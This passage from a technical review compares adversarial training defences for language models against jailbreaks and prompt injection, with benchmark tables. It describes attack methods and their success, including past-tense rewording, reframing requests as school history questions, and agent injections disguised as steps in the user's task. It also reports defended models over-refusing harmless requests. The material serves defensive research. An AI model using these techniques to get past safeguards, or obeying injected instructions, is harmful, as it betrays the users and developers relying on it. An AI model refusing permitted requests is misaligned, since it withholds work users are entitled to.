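| Gemma 2B | None added | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 100% | 4.64 |
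| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 100% | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B | None added | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 99% | 5.51 |

(The original table labels the last row CAPO, but the text and the training settings describe CAT.)

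Training included no attacks written as text, yet most of these models became harder to attack with text. CAT nearly eliminated PAIR's successes on Zephyr, but made little difference on Mistral and none on Phi-3-mini. GCG's success rate fell sharply on all four models, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have missed these differences between models.

To check that the embedding attacks were responsible, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Gemma and Phi-3-mini without these attacks. GCG's success rate changed by no more than 2.5 points. They didn't run PAIR on these control models, so we can't tell from them what caused the improvement against readable attacks.

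The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models. GCG strings are also not readable text.

### Latent adversarial training: a control tested with PAIR

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the more useful control. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, and another to do the same under combined embedding and latent attacks. The figures are averages over three training runs per method. In the prefilled attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

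| Training | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilled answer | GCG | Many examples plus GCG | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training under attack | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone stopped plain requests but left the model somewhat more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the internal attacks cut PAIR's success rate to less than a quarter of what it was with refusal training alone. This is good evidence that the perturbations themselves can improve robustness to readable attacks. The absolute rates are less reliable because, after reading the answers, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the successes counted by the automatic judge were false positives.

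The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult. One approach that worked was to present a request as a history question that had come up at school.

### The 2026 retest

Hu and colleagues attacked several of these defences in the same way, using 100 harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They counted a behaviour as broken if any attempt succeeded. They made 20 attempts per behaviour with PAIR and 1,000 with Best-of-N, which randomly scrambles words, capitals or characters in each attempt. They also sent the plain request 1,000 times to see whether the model would eventually comply by chance. Finally, they made 1,024 attempts with diffusion inpainting, which uses a diffusion language model to write prompts that fit a given harmful answer.

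The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of XSTest's safe but dangerous-looking questions that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
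| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Natural prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Natural prompts plus CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT and latent adversarial training at least halved PAIR's success rate and stopped best-of-N almost completely. Circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal representations, did well against GCG and PAIR but failed against best-of-N more than half the time. (Their XSTest score isn't comparable with the others because their training data included XSTest.)

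Inpainting defeated all four of these defences on most behaviours, possibly in part because it had about fifty times as many attempts as PAIR. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt would break 88% of behaviours in 1,024 attempts. But the change in wording must also have mattered, because sending the plain request 1,000 times broke none of the behaviours against CAT.

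On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, CAT lowered PAIR's success rate from 45% to 14%, but inpainting still succeeded on 92% of behaviours.

### Adding natural prompts to continuous training

The last two rows of the table come from Hu and colleagues' own method. The "natural prompts plus CAT" row shows distributional adversarial training, which runs embedding attacks around the 16 most effective generated prompts for each harmful behaviour. The "natural prompts only" row shows training on the same kind of prompts without embedding attacks.

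The two parts protect against different attacks. Training on natural prompts cut the success rate of inpainting to 23% but left best-of-N at 88%, while CAT lowered best-of-N but left inpainting high. Together they left 36% of behaviours open to at least one attack, compared with 88% for either part alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combination left 18% open, and CAT alone left 93%.

Much of this gain comes from inpainting, where the comparison favours Hu and colleagues' method because it trains on prompts from the same kind of generator that produces the test attack. PAIR is a fairer test because none of the training data came from it. On Llama, the combination lowered PAIR's success rate from 13% to 8%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 behaviours. The drop from 14% to zero on Qwen is more convincing.

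Both the number and the choice of prompts mattered. Training on 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced inpainting's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, the rate was 61%, worse than with a single effective prompt. This fits their argument that adversarial training needs better coverage of natural prompts.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the attacks used in latent adversarial training bring out too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. It proposes a latent attack with no preset target answer. Training with this attack made models more robust to jailbreaks without making them refuse too much.

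### Is internal training better than training on text?

Hu and colleagues' "natural prompts only" model is the closest comparison, because they kept the number of weight updates equal across the models they trained. It did as well as CAT against PAIR, with both at 13%. CAT was better against GCG, best-of-N and repeated plain requests, but it was worse against inpainting and answered fewer of the safe questions in XSTest. These results don't show that internal training is better than training on text for resisting a language model that rewrites requests. With only 100 behaviours, though, a measured 13% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 21%, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

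MixAT gives some evidence for using both. It trains on paraphrased requests, embedding attacks around them and some GCG strings. In the same tests, PAIR succeeded on 3% of behaviours against MixAT on Llama and 2% on Qwen, compared with 13% and 14% against CAT. On Llama, the two models answered about as many safe questions, so greater reluctance to answer is unlikely to explain the gap. On Qwen, though, MixAT scored much lower than CAT on XSTest (38.8% compared with 54.4%). Hu and colleagues tested MixAT models released by its developers, which differed from the CAT models in training data and settings, so the paraphrases may not be the only cause.

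Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails against inpainting because it relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG. But MixAT also uses paraphrases, and a more likely explanation is that the 40 persuasion strategies behind them cover only some of the ways to reword a request.

None of these experiments included training against an attacker that wrote readable prompts and kept adapting to the model. Hu and colleagues fixed their natural prompts before training began, so their results give little evidence of how CAT would compare with training against a search or RL attacker.

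### The past-tense failure

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite harmful requests as questions about how people did something in the past. The attack did not use the target model's answers or gradients. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 57% of requests with one attempt and 88% with 20, compared with 1% for direct requests.

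R2D2, the only model in the study trained against GCG, was the most vulnerable. Rewriting requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate against it from 23% to 98% according to a GPT-4 judge, and from 21% to 56% according to a stricter Llama judge. Rewriting them in the future tense worked nearly as well against R2D2, with a 94% success rate according to the GPT-4 judge, although it was less effective than the past tense against every other model. R2D2 therefore seems to be vulnerable to rewording in general.

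Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared the past-tense attack with GCG strings built on the open model Vicuna. By the Llama judge, the GCG strings succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack's success rate rose from 47% to 65%. OpenAI's later training evidently protected GPT-4o against the gradient-built strings but not against the simpler past-tense attack.

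Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed this weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5% of the data, the attack's success rate on 50 other harmful requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack's success rate was 24% and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

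Translation is a less settled case. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that jailbroke GPT-4 by translating requests into languages with little training data, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that safety training tends to carry over between languages. Both can be true if it carries over mainly to languages the model knows well. Both findings concern ordinary safety training, and neither paper tested translation against models trained on internal attacks. Hu and colleagues didn't test the past tense either, so for white-box training, the past-tense failure has been shown only for R2D2, whose attacker searched over token strings.

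### WARDEN: giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues try to improve continuous training without changing the attacks. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss equally over all the attacked examples in a batch. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, gives example i the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big(\mathcal L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathcal L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)\big)}$$

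where ℒᵢ is the example's loss, κ is a constant and λ adjusts during training. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the hardest example gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share. If λ + κ is 1, it gets 71%. In one version of WARDEN, λ is learned gradually along with the model's weights. In the other, the developer calculates the best value for each batch.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests with four attacks: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

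| Model | Training | Human-written jailbreaks | Average of four attacks | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 29% | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO with WARDEN, λ calculated | 7.5% | 20.6% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 13% | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO with WARDEN, λ calculated | 8.5% | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 0% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT with WARDEN, λ learned | 0% | 0% | 65% |
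| Llama 3 8B | CAT with WARDEN, λ calculated | 0.5% | 4.5% | 100% |

On Mistral, WARDEN more than halved the average attack success rate with almost no downside. On Zephyr, it also lowered the rate, but the model refused more than half of the harmless commands. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With λ fixed at 5, the average rate on Mistral was 53.6%, worse than CAPO without any reweighting.

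WARDEN can only give more weight to attacks that the training method already finds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks, and they did not test PAIR.

### Over-refusal and weak test attacks

A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing more, which explains some but not all of the results above. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO was more robust than CAT to PAIR and also answered more harmless commands. On Llama 3, distributional adversarial training had the same XSTest score as CAT but was far more robust to inpainting. But when Hu and colleagues adjusted their method to answer almost as many safe questions as the original model, it was only about as robust to inpainting as the earlier defences. Much of its protection against inpainting therefore seems to depend on refusing more often.

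The usual tests of usefulness can miss this cost. Sheshadri and colleagues' defended Llama 3 answered 99.8% of their benign requests, but Hu and colleagues measured only 44.4% on XSTest for latent adversarial training on the same model. MMLU normally presents its questions without chat formatting. When Xhonneux and colleagues added it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions and the defended Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

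Weak attacks can make a defence look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 3.3% against their defended Llama 3, while Hu and colleagues measured 15%. Against the undefended model, the rates were 8.9% and 30%, so Hu and colleagues probably used a stronger version of the attack. The defence reduced PAIR's success rate by at least half in both studies, so the relative improvement is more trustworthy than either absolute figure.

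Human-written jailbreaks are an especially weak test because nobody revises them for the model under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CAT lowered the success rate of these jailbreaks on Mistral from 77.5% to 2.5%. PAIR, an adaptive attack, still succeeded 77.5% of the time against Xhonneux and colleagues' CAT-trained Mistral. The two results come from separate training runs, but the large gap suggests that resistance to static jailbreaks is a poor predictor of resistance to adaptive ones.

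### From jailbreaks to text inserted in data

These jailbreak tests all measure whether a model will produce harmful content for its user. They include no tool outputs, so they can't measure whether a model distinguishes the user's instructions from a stranger's. A model could pass every test by recognising dangerous topics and still forward a mailbox because an email contained instructions to do so. The usefulness scores also don't show whether an agent would finish its task after ignoring an injection.

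In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used some attacks that insert text into data, which is closer to the structure of an injection. They studied three kinds of model that score texts: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which rate a language model's answers. They trained each kind separately on token swaps chosen with gradients, on embedding attacks and on inserted text.

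In one test, they inserted a random sentence into a good passage or answer and counted the attack as a success if the score went up. In the other, they inserted the search query into an irrelevant passage and counted the attack as a success if the passage ranked first. The table gives the success rates for training at medium strength.

| Model and inserted text | No adversarial training | Token swaps | Embedding attacks | Inserted text |
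|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, random sentence | 31.2% | 30.2% | 28.2% | 10.2% |
| Retriever, search query | 4.31% | 3.74% | 3.99% | 1.70% |
| Reranker, random sentence | 21.1% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.20% |
| Reranker, search query | 3.08% | 2.96% | 3.29% | 0.03% |
| Reward model, random sentence | 2.33% | 2.04% | 1.99% | 0.03% |

Both kinds of gradient-based training had little effect on robustness to inserted text, while training on inserted text had a large effect. However, stronger embedding training helped retrievers, but not reward models, resist random sentences.

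Transfer in the other direction was also uneven. After training on inserted text, rerankers became slightly easier to fool with token swaps, which took an average of 52 edits instead of 62. Reward models became harder to fool, with the average rising from 94 edits to 142, compared with 123 after embedding training. These averages come from a search that could test 256 candidates at each of 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller search budgets made the models look more robust than they were.

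Training on inserted text had an advantage because it resembled the test, although the test used different random sentences. The embedding attacker was also weak, taking one step where CAT's attacker takes ten. The experiment can't show whether an agent would obey injected instructions, because the random sentences contain none and a scoring model takes no actions. It does show that robustness to small changes in existing text need not extend to added text, even when the added text is random.

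Tamber and colleagues got the broadest protection by training a reranker on a combination of gradient-guided swaps, embedding attacks, inserted text and simple edits such as misspellings. Attacks using random sentences succeeded against it 0.32% of the time, nearly as rarely as against a reranker trained on inserted text alone, and token-swap attacks needed 151 edits on average. The combined reranker also ranked ordinary search results slightly better than the one with no adversarial training.

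## Prompt-injection experiments: which training attacker leaves the more robust model

Chen and colleagues come closest to comparing training attackers directly on prompt injection. They trained the same Llama model with fixed text attacks, with embedding attacks and with a search attacker. They started from Meta-SecAlign, the defence against which static templates succeeded in 1.8% of cases and a genetic search succeeded in 89.1%.

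### Meta-SecAlign: fixed attacks and a preference loss

Meta-SecAlign builds its training data without hand labeling from an ordinary instruction-following dataset, where each example pairs a user's instruction with data to apply it to. For each example, the developer picks a second one at random and uses a fixed template to insert the second example's instruction at the beginning or end of the first example's data. The undefended model then writes two answers. The preferred answer, y_w, responds to the user's instruction with no injection present. The rejected answer, y_l, responds to the inserted instruction.

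Untrusted data goes into a message with its own role, "input", separate from the user's role, so the model always receives a clear signal about which text to distrust. Chen and colleagues assume that the surrounding software stops an attacker from breaking out of this message, though the attacker can still imitate the role markers in ordinary text.

The loss is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one answer to another. It depends on how strongly the model prefers y_w to y_l for an input x:

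$$d_\theta(x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer y. If d₀ is the same preference in a frozen copy of the undefended model, and x_inj is the input with the injection, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-d_0(x_{\text{inj}})\,]\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to the old one.

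DPO keeps the defended model close to the original, which makes sense when the original behaves well. On injected inputs, the original follows the injection, so DPO holds the defended model near the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

### SecPO: comparing with the clean input

An ideal defended model would respond to an injected input exactly as the undefended model responds to the same input without the injection. Nobody has such a model, but its output probabilities are available during training, because the developer made the injected input and still has the clean version. SecPO puts those probabilities into the loss:

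$$\mathcal L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-d_0(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big)$$

The only change is that the frozen copy receives the clean input. CAPO, the embedding-attack method for jailbreaks, also compares against the clean prompt.

For any single example, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction but differ in size and in when they become negligible. Their size is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the quantity inside σ in the loss, so they shrink towards zero as m grows. If an injection shifts the undefended model's log-probabilities by 50 in favour of the attacker's answer and β is 0.1, m is always 5 lower under SecPO than under DPO.

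| Stage of training | m under DPO | Push under DPO | m under SecPO | Push under SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | −5 | 0.99 |
| Training has undone the shift of 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.50 |

DPO has almost stopped updating the model by the time the model's preference returns to what it was without the injection, while SecPO is still updating it. This difference is largest for examples where the injection worked best on the undefended model, so SecPO isn't equivalent to DPO with a higher learning rate. In training runs on the same fixed attacks, DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected answer to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

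Chen and colleagues also prove that minimising the SecPO loss amounts to maximising a reward for secure answers while staying close to the ideal model. The proof assumes that the preference labels come from a particular probabilistic model of choice, but their labels are fixed in advance, so the result is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee.

### Why Chen and colleagues chose a search attacker

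Changing the loss doesn't make the fixed attacks stronger. To find stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues considered all three kinds of attacker. They rejected RL attackers because the attacker would have to keep training alongside the defender, which they consider almost infeasible outside the largest companies. They rejected GCG-style gradient attacks because even the fastest versions take about one GPU-minute per example. Embedding attacks took less compute but didn't work well in a trial. That left black-box search, which developers can run in parallel through commercial model services.

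The method runs PAIR on every training example. It starts eight searches from different templates, such as claims of authority, corrections to the task or appeals to urgency, and runs each for 30 rounds. The developer then trains on the highest-scoring of the 240 injections, whether or not it succeeded. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

Compute is a weaker objection to gradient search than it seems. At one GPU-minute per example, using it to attack all 19,157 training examples once would take about 319 GPU-hours, compared with 288 for the whole SecPO run. SecPO's search also needed about 4.6 million trial answers from the model in training and a similar number of calls to each of two Gemini models, which wrote and judged the injections on external hardware.

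He and colleagues considered the same trade-off but chose to train on an RL attacker's injections because search would take too much compute. The two decisions are compatible because an attempt requires only one model answer in Chen and colleagues' training data, but a whole agent run with several tool calls in He and colleagues'. He and colleagues also attack only the original, frozen model, so their attacker doesn't have to keep up with a changing defender. Neither team trained the same defender on both kinds of attack, so their choices are little evidence of whether search or reinforcement learning produces better training data.

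### Embedding attacks on injected text

Chen and colleagues tested embedding attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign's data and the DPO loss. They added ten trainable vectors to each text injection, since shifting existing embeddings can't insert anything. The vectors started as the embeddings of ten common words such as "the" and "and". For each example, the attacker adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the injection-following answer more likely, and the developer then updated the model.

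The vectors were scattered through the injection, placed in a block between two sentences, or placed in a block at the end. Testing each position with two attack lengths gave six configurations. The table gives the attack success rate on SEP, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks. The attacker succeeds on a case if any of six static templates works. The last column averages six tests of usefulness, three of which are also shown separately.

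| Training attack | Steps | SEP ASR, static | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| Static text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% | 24.0% | 47.3% |
| Embeddings, scattered | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% | 18.3% | 48.2% |
| Embeddings, scattered | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% | 17.2% | 43.9% |
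| Embeddings, between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% | 18.4% | 48.1% |
| Embeddings, between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% | 16.9% | 38.4% |
| Embeddings, at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% | 19.6% | 46.4% |
| Embeddings, at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% | 17.0% | 43.0% |

None of the six did better than static text. Longer attacks increased robustness in every position, but they also made the model less useful, and much less useful when the vectors were placed between sentences.

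This experiment provides almost no evidence about robustness to adaptive attackers. Its only security measure uses six static templates, which resemble the attacks in the static training data. More importantly, training on the search attacker's text with the same DPO loss didn't improve this measure either. That model scored 2.3%, slightly worse than static training and about the same as the two best embedding configurations, but it was far more robust to adaptive attacks, as the next table shows. An embedding-trained model might also have been more robust to adaptive attacks, and running the genetic search against the six models would have tested this.

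The loss of usefulness is better evidence against the method, at least at ten steps. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 isn't, because training on searched text with DPO caused a similar drop, to 19.4%. The experiment also covered only one small model, one loss function and a few settings. Neither Chen and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained a comparison model on GCG strings or on perturbations to hidden layers, so the case for or against using those two attackers on injections still rests on jailbreak results and theory.

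### What the search attacker adds, and what the loss adds

Chen and colleagues tested their main models with three adaptive attacks not used in training. Genetic search and TAP had up to 800 attempts per case. The researchers trained PISmith, the RL attacker, afresh against each model and then gave it ten attempts. For training, the researchers attacked Llama's checkpoints directly, then reused the resulting injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

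| Model | Training attack | Loss | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Static text | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched text | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched text | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Static text | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched text | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 88.5% |
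| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched text | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 89.1% |

With the training loss held fixed, replacing static attacks with searched ones cut genetic search's success rate against Llama by about two-thirds. Switching to the new loss then cut the remaining success rate by more than half. On Qwen, changing the loss reduced genetic search's success more than changing the attacks did. The reused injections may have been less suited to Qwen, since the search had tuned them against a different model. But PISmith's success rate fell more on Qwen than on Llama, so that can't be the whole explanation.

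No model trained on static attacks with the SecPO loss was tested against the three adaptive attacks, so we don't know how much the loss alone would protect against them. In tests with static attacks on agents, the loss lowered the attack success rate against Qwen from 2.2% to 0.7% on AgentDojo and from 4.8% to 1.1% on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must change their plans according to what they read.

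TAP and genetic search work much like PAIR, the attacker used in training, so the gains against PISmith are better evidence that the robustness extends beyond one family of attacks.

A second experiment isolates the attacker more cleanly because it changes only the injections in the training set. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B twice with SecOPD, a different training method in which the model learns from a teacher that sees the data without the injection. Replacing the original injections with ones found by search lowered the success rate of genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%, and that of PISmith from 9.0% to 0.4%. On 1,838 fixed injections from DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, the success rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. Evidently, the benefit of training on stronger text attacks isn't limited to one training loss.

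### From single answers to agents and images

Chen and colleagues' training examples contain no tool calls, but they also tested the Qwen model as an agent on 80 AgentDojo cases, allowing genetic search 800 attempts at each. The attack succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the otherwise undefended model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO trained with searched attacks. All three also had a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request. With only 80 cases, the true rate for SecPO could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%, but the gap between it and the other two is far too large to be chance. The comparison changes both the training attacker and the loss, so it can't show how much each contributed to robustness on agents.

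Successful attacks were also more expensive against the SecPO model, averaging $34.90 and 227 queries, compared with $5.92 and 109 queries against Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO agent completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, the same share as the undefended agent. Meta-SecAlign completed 76.7%, which is three more of the 60 tasks.

The SecPO model's robustness also carried over to images. In a test where the attacker wrote instructions onto an image and revised them up to 1,600 times, the attack success rate was 0% against the SecPO model on all three attack goals, compared with 77% to 100% against Meta-SecAlign.

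Chen and colleagues read 147 of the attacks that still worked on agents. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one, the tests required extra code according to a project's README file, and the agent wrote and ran it while fixing the problem the user had asked about. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack.

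### Training on text, testing with GCG

Chen and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B whether training on readable attacks leaves a model exposed to gradient search, which would give developers a reason to train against both. With the SecPO loss, the gradient attack GCG succeeded in 15.4% of cases after static training and 5.8% after training on searched text. With the DPO loss, it succeeded in 8.7% after training on searched text.

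Training on readable attacks therefore protected the model against a white-box attack not used in training. But a second attack, which uses the model's embeddings to build imitation role markers, succeeded more often after training on searched text (10.6%) than after static training (6.0%). The training search rewrites instructions in ordinary language, so it may rarely produce anything like a fake marker.

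This test shows that training on text attacks helps against gradient attacks. A supporter of white-box training would want the reverse, in which a model trained on gradient attacks faces an adaptive text attacker using prompt injections, but no one has run that experiment.

### A more successful attacker can give worse training data

Chen and colleagues' results might suggest that the strongest available text attacker is the best one to train a model against. To test this, He and colleagues trained two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, for 250 steps each against an undefended agent. They used 560 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDyn, and kept every injection that succeeded during training.

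They then trained the agent on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the agent learned to copy the actions it had taken on clean data. In reinforcement learning, it tried the attacked tasks itself and earned a reward of 1 only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training: TAP, genetic search and ChatInject, a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates. The last row for each model is for PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He and colleagues developed.

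| Model | Training attacker | Training tasks broken | Injections collected | Worst ASR after RL | Worst ASR after SFT | Benign utility after RL | Benign utility after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
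| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

On Qwen, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left the agent more vulnerable than reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. Training on RL-Hammer's attacks also produced the more robust agent in both Llama settings. The exception was SFT on Qwen, where PISmith's data produced a slightly more robust agent.

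With 40 cases, each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the attack success rate. Three of the four differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are one or two cases. The fourth is 19 cases against 11, which is suggestive but could be chance, and the agent with the higher attack success rate was also more useful. These results support the claim that breaking more training tasks doesn't guarantee a more robust model, but they don't establish that PISmith's data is worse.

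The SFT columns also need caution. Llama completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training but only about 16% after SFT on either older collection, so some attacks may fail because the model has become worse at completing tasks in general.

### Rewarding the attacker for new strategies

He and colleagues suspect that mode collapse is why the defender learns little from the older attackers' extra successes. To prevent this collapse, PIPETTE-Red builds the list of known strategies, which they call a dictionary, into the attacker's reward.

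The dictionary starts from a language model's descriptions of the successful injections, which leave out details such as account numbers. One strategy in the resulting dictionary pretends that the user's task is already finished. Another disguises the injected task as an item on a to-do list. A second model turns each description into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix X. The algorithm then solves

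$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

The 32 columns of D are the strategies, and Γ contains the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term makes the combinations match the original descriptions. The second makes most entries of Γ zero, so each description uses only a few strategies. A single injection can therefore count as a mixture of two known strategies instead of something new.

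A new injection's explainability score, ES, is the same rating from 0 to 1 that He and colleagues used to measure mode collapse. It covers only the strategies that best reconstruct the injection's description. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\begin{cases}1-\text{ES}&\text{if the injection succeeds}\\0&\text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

A successful injection with an ES of 0.75 receives a reward of 0.25, and one that the dictionary can't explain at all receives 1. Failed injections receive 0, so the attacker can't get a reward by writing nonsense.

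PIPETTE-Red calculates a separate GRPO advantage for this novelty reward and adds it, at half weight, to the advantage for success. The attacker can then learn even when every injection in a group succeeds, because the successes can earn different novelty rewards.

The dictionary changes every 25 steps but keeps its old entries, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an abandoned strategy. A new description is added only if its ES is below 0.5, which keeps near-copies from crowding out rare strategies. By the end, the dictionaries explained unseen ChatInject attacks with a score of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, more than twice RL-Hammer's scores.

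Training on PIPETTE-Red's injections gave the lowest attack success rate in all four settings. The clearest comparison is with PISmith after reinforcement learning on Qwen, because the two agents were almost equally useful. Attacks succeeded in 8 of the 40 cases against the agent trained on PIPETTE-Red's data, and in 19 against the one trained on PISmith's.

The dictionary may not be the only reason for PIPETTE-Red's result. PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 task pairs in each step, while the other two attackers worked on four. Over 250 steps, it made 3,000 visits to the 560 pairs and the others made 1,000 each, so its collection could cover more kinds of task as well as more strategies. Testing PIPETTE-Red without the novelty reward would have shown which mattered. He et al. acknowledge the difference in sampling and that they haven't checked the grader's scores against human judgement.

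### Training the agent without teaching it to give up

PIPETTE-Blue, the other half of PIPETTE, trains the defender with more detailed feedback than a single reward for a whole run. A single reward doesn't distinguish an agent that obeyed an injection from one that ignored it but stopped too early.

Before each action, the agent reasons through two checks: whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every tool call it plans serves the user's request. A judge model rewards it for making these checks properly. The agent also gets a score for every token it writes while an injection is in its context. The developer knows exactly where the injection is, so it can ask how likely the agent would be to write token y_j after an instruction to ignore the injection, z⁺, and after an instruction to obey it, z⁻:

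$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^-,y_{<j})}$$

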